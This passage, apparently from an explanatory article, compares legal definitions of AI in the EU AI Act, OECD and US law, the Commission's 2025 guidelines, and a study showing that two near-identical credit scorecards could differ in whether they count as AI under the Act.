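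Because of the change, officials do not have to find a clear goal for a chatbot or an image generator. However, the European Commission says an observer may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour. An observer could do that for Russell and Norvig's clock, so the clause probably excludes very little.

The definition depends mostly on the word "infers", whose meaning changed between the OECD's version and the EU's. For the OECD, a system infers when it receives input and computes an output through one or more models, as an image-recognition network does when it turns a photograph into a label. Recital 12, part of the explanatory introduction to the AI Act, adds another meaning, the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. This derivation mostly happens while developers are building the system. A finished program that applies a formula may therefore infer in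 the first sense regardless of who or what worked out the formula, but whether it infers in the second sense depends largely on whether a person or a learning algorithm worked it out.

The OECD also reworded the clause on autonomy because "operate with varying levels" could suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time, but the AI Act kept the old phrase.

### Two American definitions

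Congress had already written rationality into law in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which lists five kinds of system or technique that count as artificial intelligence. One is a system designed to think or act like a human. Another is a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or a robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting. These two entries cover three of the four approaches in Russell and Norvig's table, leaving out only the laws of thought. A program has to fit only one entry, so Congress did not choose between the approaches. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of definitions, traces nearly all existing and proposed legal definitions of AI to four families, one of which descends from this act.

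Congress used a different definition in a law of January 2021, now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) as 15 U.S.C. 9401. Its first sentence nearly repeats the OECD's 2019 wording, including the human-defined objectives. The second also requires AI systems to use their inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments", turn these perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. This definition comes closer than those in the other statutes to requiring an accurate picture of the situation, although it does not say that the models must be accurate. Its reference to human-defined objectives also fits ChatGPT poorly if the OECD is right about where a language model's objectives come from.

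President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, borrowed this definition. Under the order, any software or hardware that operated "in whole or in part" using AI was an AI system, so one small AI feature was enough to make a whole product count as one.

### What the European Commission excludes

Recital 12 of the AI Act says the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission tried to draw this line more exactly in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it approved in draft that February and formally adopted in July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission intends to update them as new cases arise.

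The guidelines accept two groups of techniques as AI: machine learning, and reasoning from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis used the second. The guidelines also describe four kinds of system that fall outside the definition.

Basic data processing follows fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling, either in use or during development. One example is a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Another is a sales dashboard that only displays totals and trends, without recommending which products to promote.

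The exclusion for mathematical optimisation covers programs that speed up or approximate an established calculation, even if they use machine learning to do it. A weather model, for example, may replace slow equations for cloud physics with a learned approximation. The European Commission admits that such systems can infer, but says that their adjustments improve the computation and do not change their decision-making "in an intelligent way". It adds that long-established use may be a sign that a system is only processing data, a test uncomfortably close to Tesler's joke that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

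Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Programs that use them apply rules fixed in advance and do not learn from data.

The exclusion for simple prediction covers systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. Unusually, this exclusion depends on how well a system performs. Read literally, it would exclude an elaborate neural network for predicting share prices if the network did no better than the historical average.

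### A spreadsheet, a chess program and a chatbot

An ordinary spreadsheet falls outside the AI Act because the European Commission names it as an example of basic data processing. The goal-based definition also excludes it, but because a spreadsheet, like a calculator, serves its user's objective and has none of its own. The Commission's exclusion ends if the manufacturer adds AI functions. Someone applying the goal-based definition would then have to decide whether the agent is the added AI or the whole spreadsheet.

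The legal and goal-based definitions classify some chess programs differently. The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches through moves and replies and judges positions by rules fixed in advance, without learning from data. Deep Blue worked largely like this, so it would probably fall outside the legal definition. Stockfish probably falls inside it because its neural network learned from data. Both programs are intelligent within chess under the goal-based definition. Replacing a program's hand-written rules with learned ones could therefore change its legal status without changing its objective or what it perceives.

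The Commission's reason is that heuristic methods may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn from experience. This is closer to Chollet's or Wang's idea of intelligence than to Russell's. It also gives little reason to separate these two programs, since neither can play anything but chess. A lawyer could argue that the first program falls under the definition, because the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI.

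A chatbot built on a language model is an easier case, because the guidelines mention both language models that learn to predict the next piece of text and systems that generate new text. The Commission also separates such a system's objective from its intended purpose. A company's assistant may have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, and the purpose of helping one department with its work. Under the goal-based definition, the assistant's intelligence would depend on how well it does at whichever of these the observer chose. Under the Act, it is an AI system even if it gets most answers wrong.

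| System | Commission's guidelines | Goal-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spreadsheet | Not AI | Not intelligent, as it has no objective of its own |
| Chess program with hand-written evaluation | Not AI, though the guidelines are inconsistent | Intelligent within chess |
| Chess program with learned evaluation | Probably AI | Intelligent within chess |
| Chatbot built on a language model | AI | Intelligent to the extent that it succeeds |

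Expert systems are harder to classify. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules, which suggests the definition excludes it, but the program combined those rules to reach conclusions about patients its builders had never seen. The guidelines include early medical expert systems for roughly this reason, yet later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without specifying which ones.

### Two ways to build a credit score

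The legal status of credit scoring, which the AI Act lists among its high-risk uses, matters much more than that of a chess program. Banks often calculate credit scores with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. The guidelines name logistic regression in the paragraph that excludes mathematical optimisation. If they exclude the method altogether, many of the systems that legislators apparently wanted to regulate do not count as AI under the Act.

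Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, finds that paragraph confusing. The paragraph says that regression models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas Recital 12 says that inferring goes beyond such processing. The link to optimisation is also unclear, because developers fit nearly every machine-learning model by minimising its errors, which is itself optimisation.

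The drafting history does not settle whether the Act's definition covers statistical methods such as logistic regression. The first draft had an annex of AI techniques that included general statistical methods, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. A later compromise draft removed the annex but named logistic regression as a kind of machine learning. The definition in the final text names no techniques.

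Poretschkin proposes to grade systems by how much the data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Automatic choice of which facts to include |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree |
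| 4 | How the system represents its inputs | Neural network |

Level 0 is outside the Act's definition, and levels 3 and 4 fit it well. Level 1 is outside if the guidelines exclude regression. But fitting a formula's numbers to data could also count as deriving a model from data, which would put level 1 inside the definition.

Poretschkin's team built two scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each fact and adds them up. In one example, an applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, and one who has been late once loses 13. Every 20 points double the odds of avoiding a serious default, so one late payment, a difference of 21 points, roughly halves those odds.

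An algorithm decided where to divide each fact into ranges and which facts to use for the first scorecard. People made these decisions by hand for the second, after studying tables of past defaults. Logistic regression then set the weights for both. The team grades a whole system by its most data-driven step, so the first scorecard reaches level 3 and the second only level 1.

The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the first scorecard rated the defaulter as the greater risk 85.2% of the time, and the second did so 85.0% of the time. For late payments, both methods produced the same ranges. Judged by their success, the scorecards are hardly distinguishable, but on one reading of the guidelines the first is a high-risk AI system and the second is not AI. On that reading, a bank could avoid the Act's duties by having its staff draw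 the ranges by hand, and its applicants would notice very little difference.

The Act's autonomy requirement would not separate the two scorecards, because autonomy in the Act mostly means running without human intervention, which both scorecards and much ordinary software can do. Poretschkin notes that in Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own percepts and learning instead of its designer's knowledge, a definition that would separate the scorecards.

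Some of these problems may come from relying on one definition to decide what a law covers. Poretschkin cites an argument that AI regulation should not rely on a definition of AI, because most existing definitions do not meet the requirements for legal ones. A law could instead name the uses that worry legislators, such as deciding who gets a loan, and cover every program used for them. The AI Act partly does this. It applies only to systems that count as AI, but the European Commission expects the vast majority of those to face no requirements under the Act, because their uses are not risky enough.

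### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing what counts as an AI system. In the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only changes to the Act's list of definitions are new definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones, and a rewritten definition of "safety component". That definition helps determine whether an AI system inside a product such as a machine is high-risk.

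The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in its recitals that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, which gives banks more time to prepare. However, whether a hand-built scorecard is AI still depends on how the Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, interprets the word "infers".
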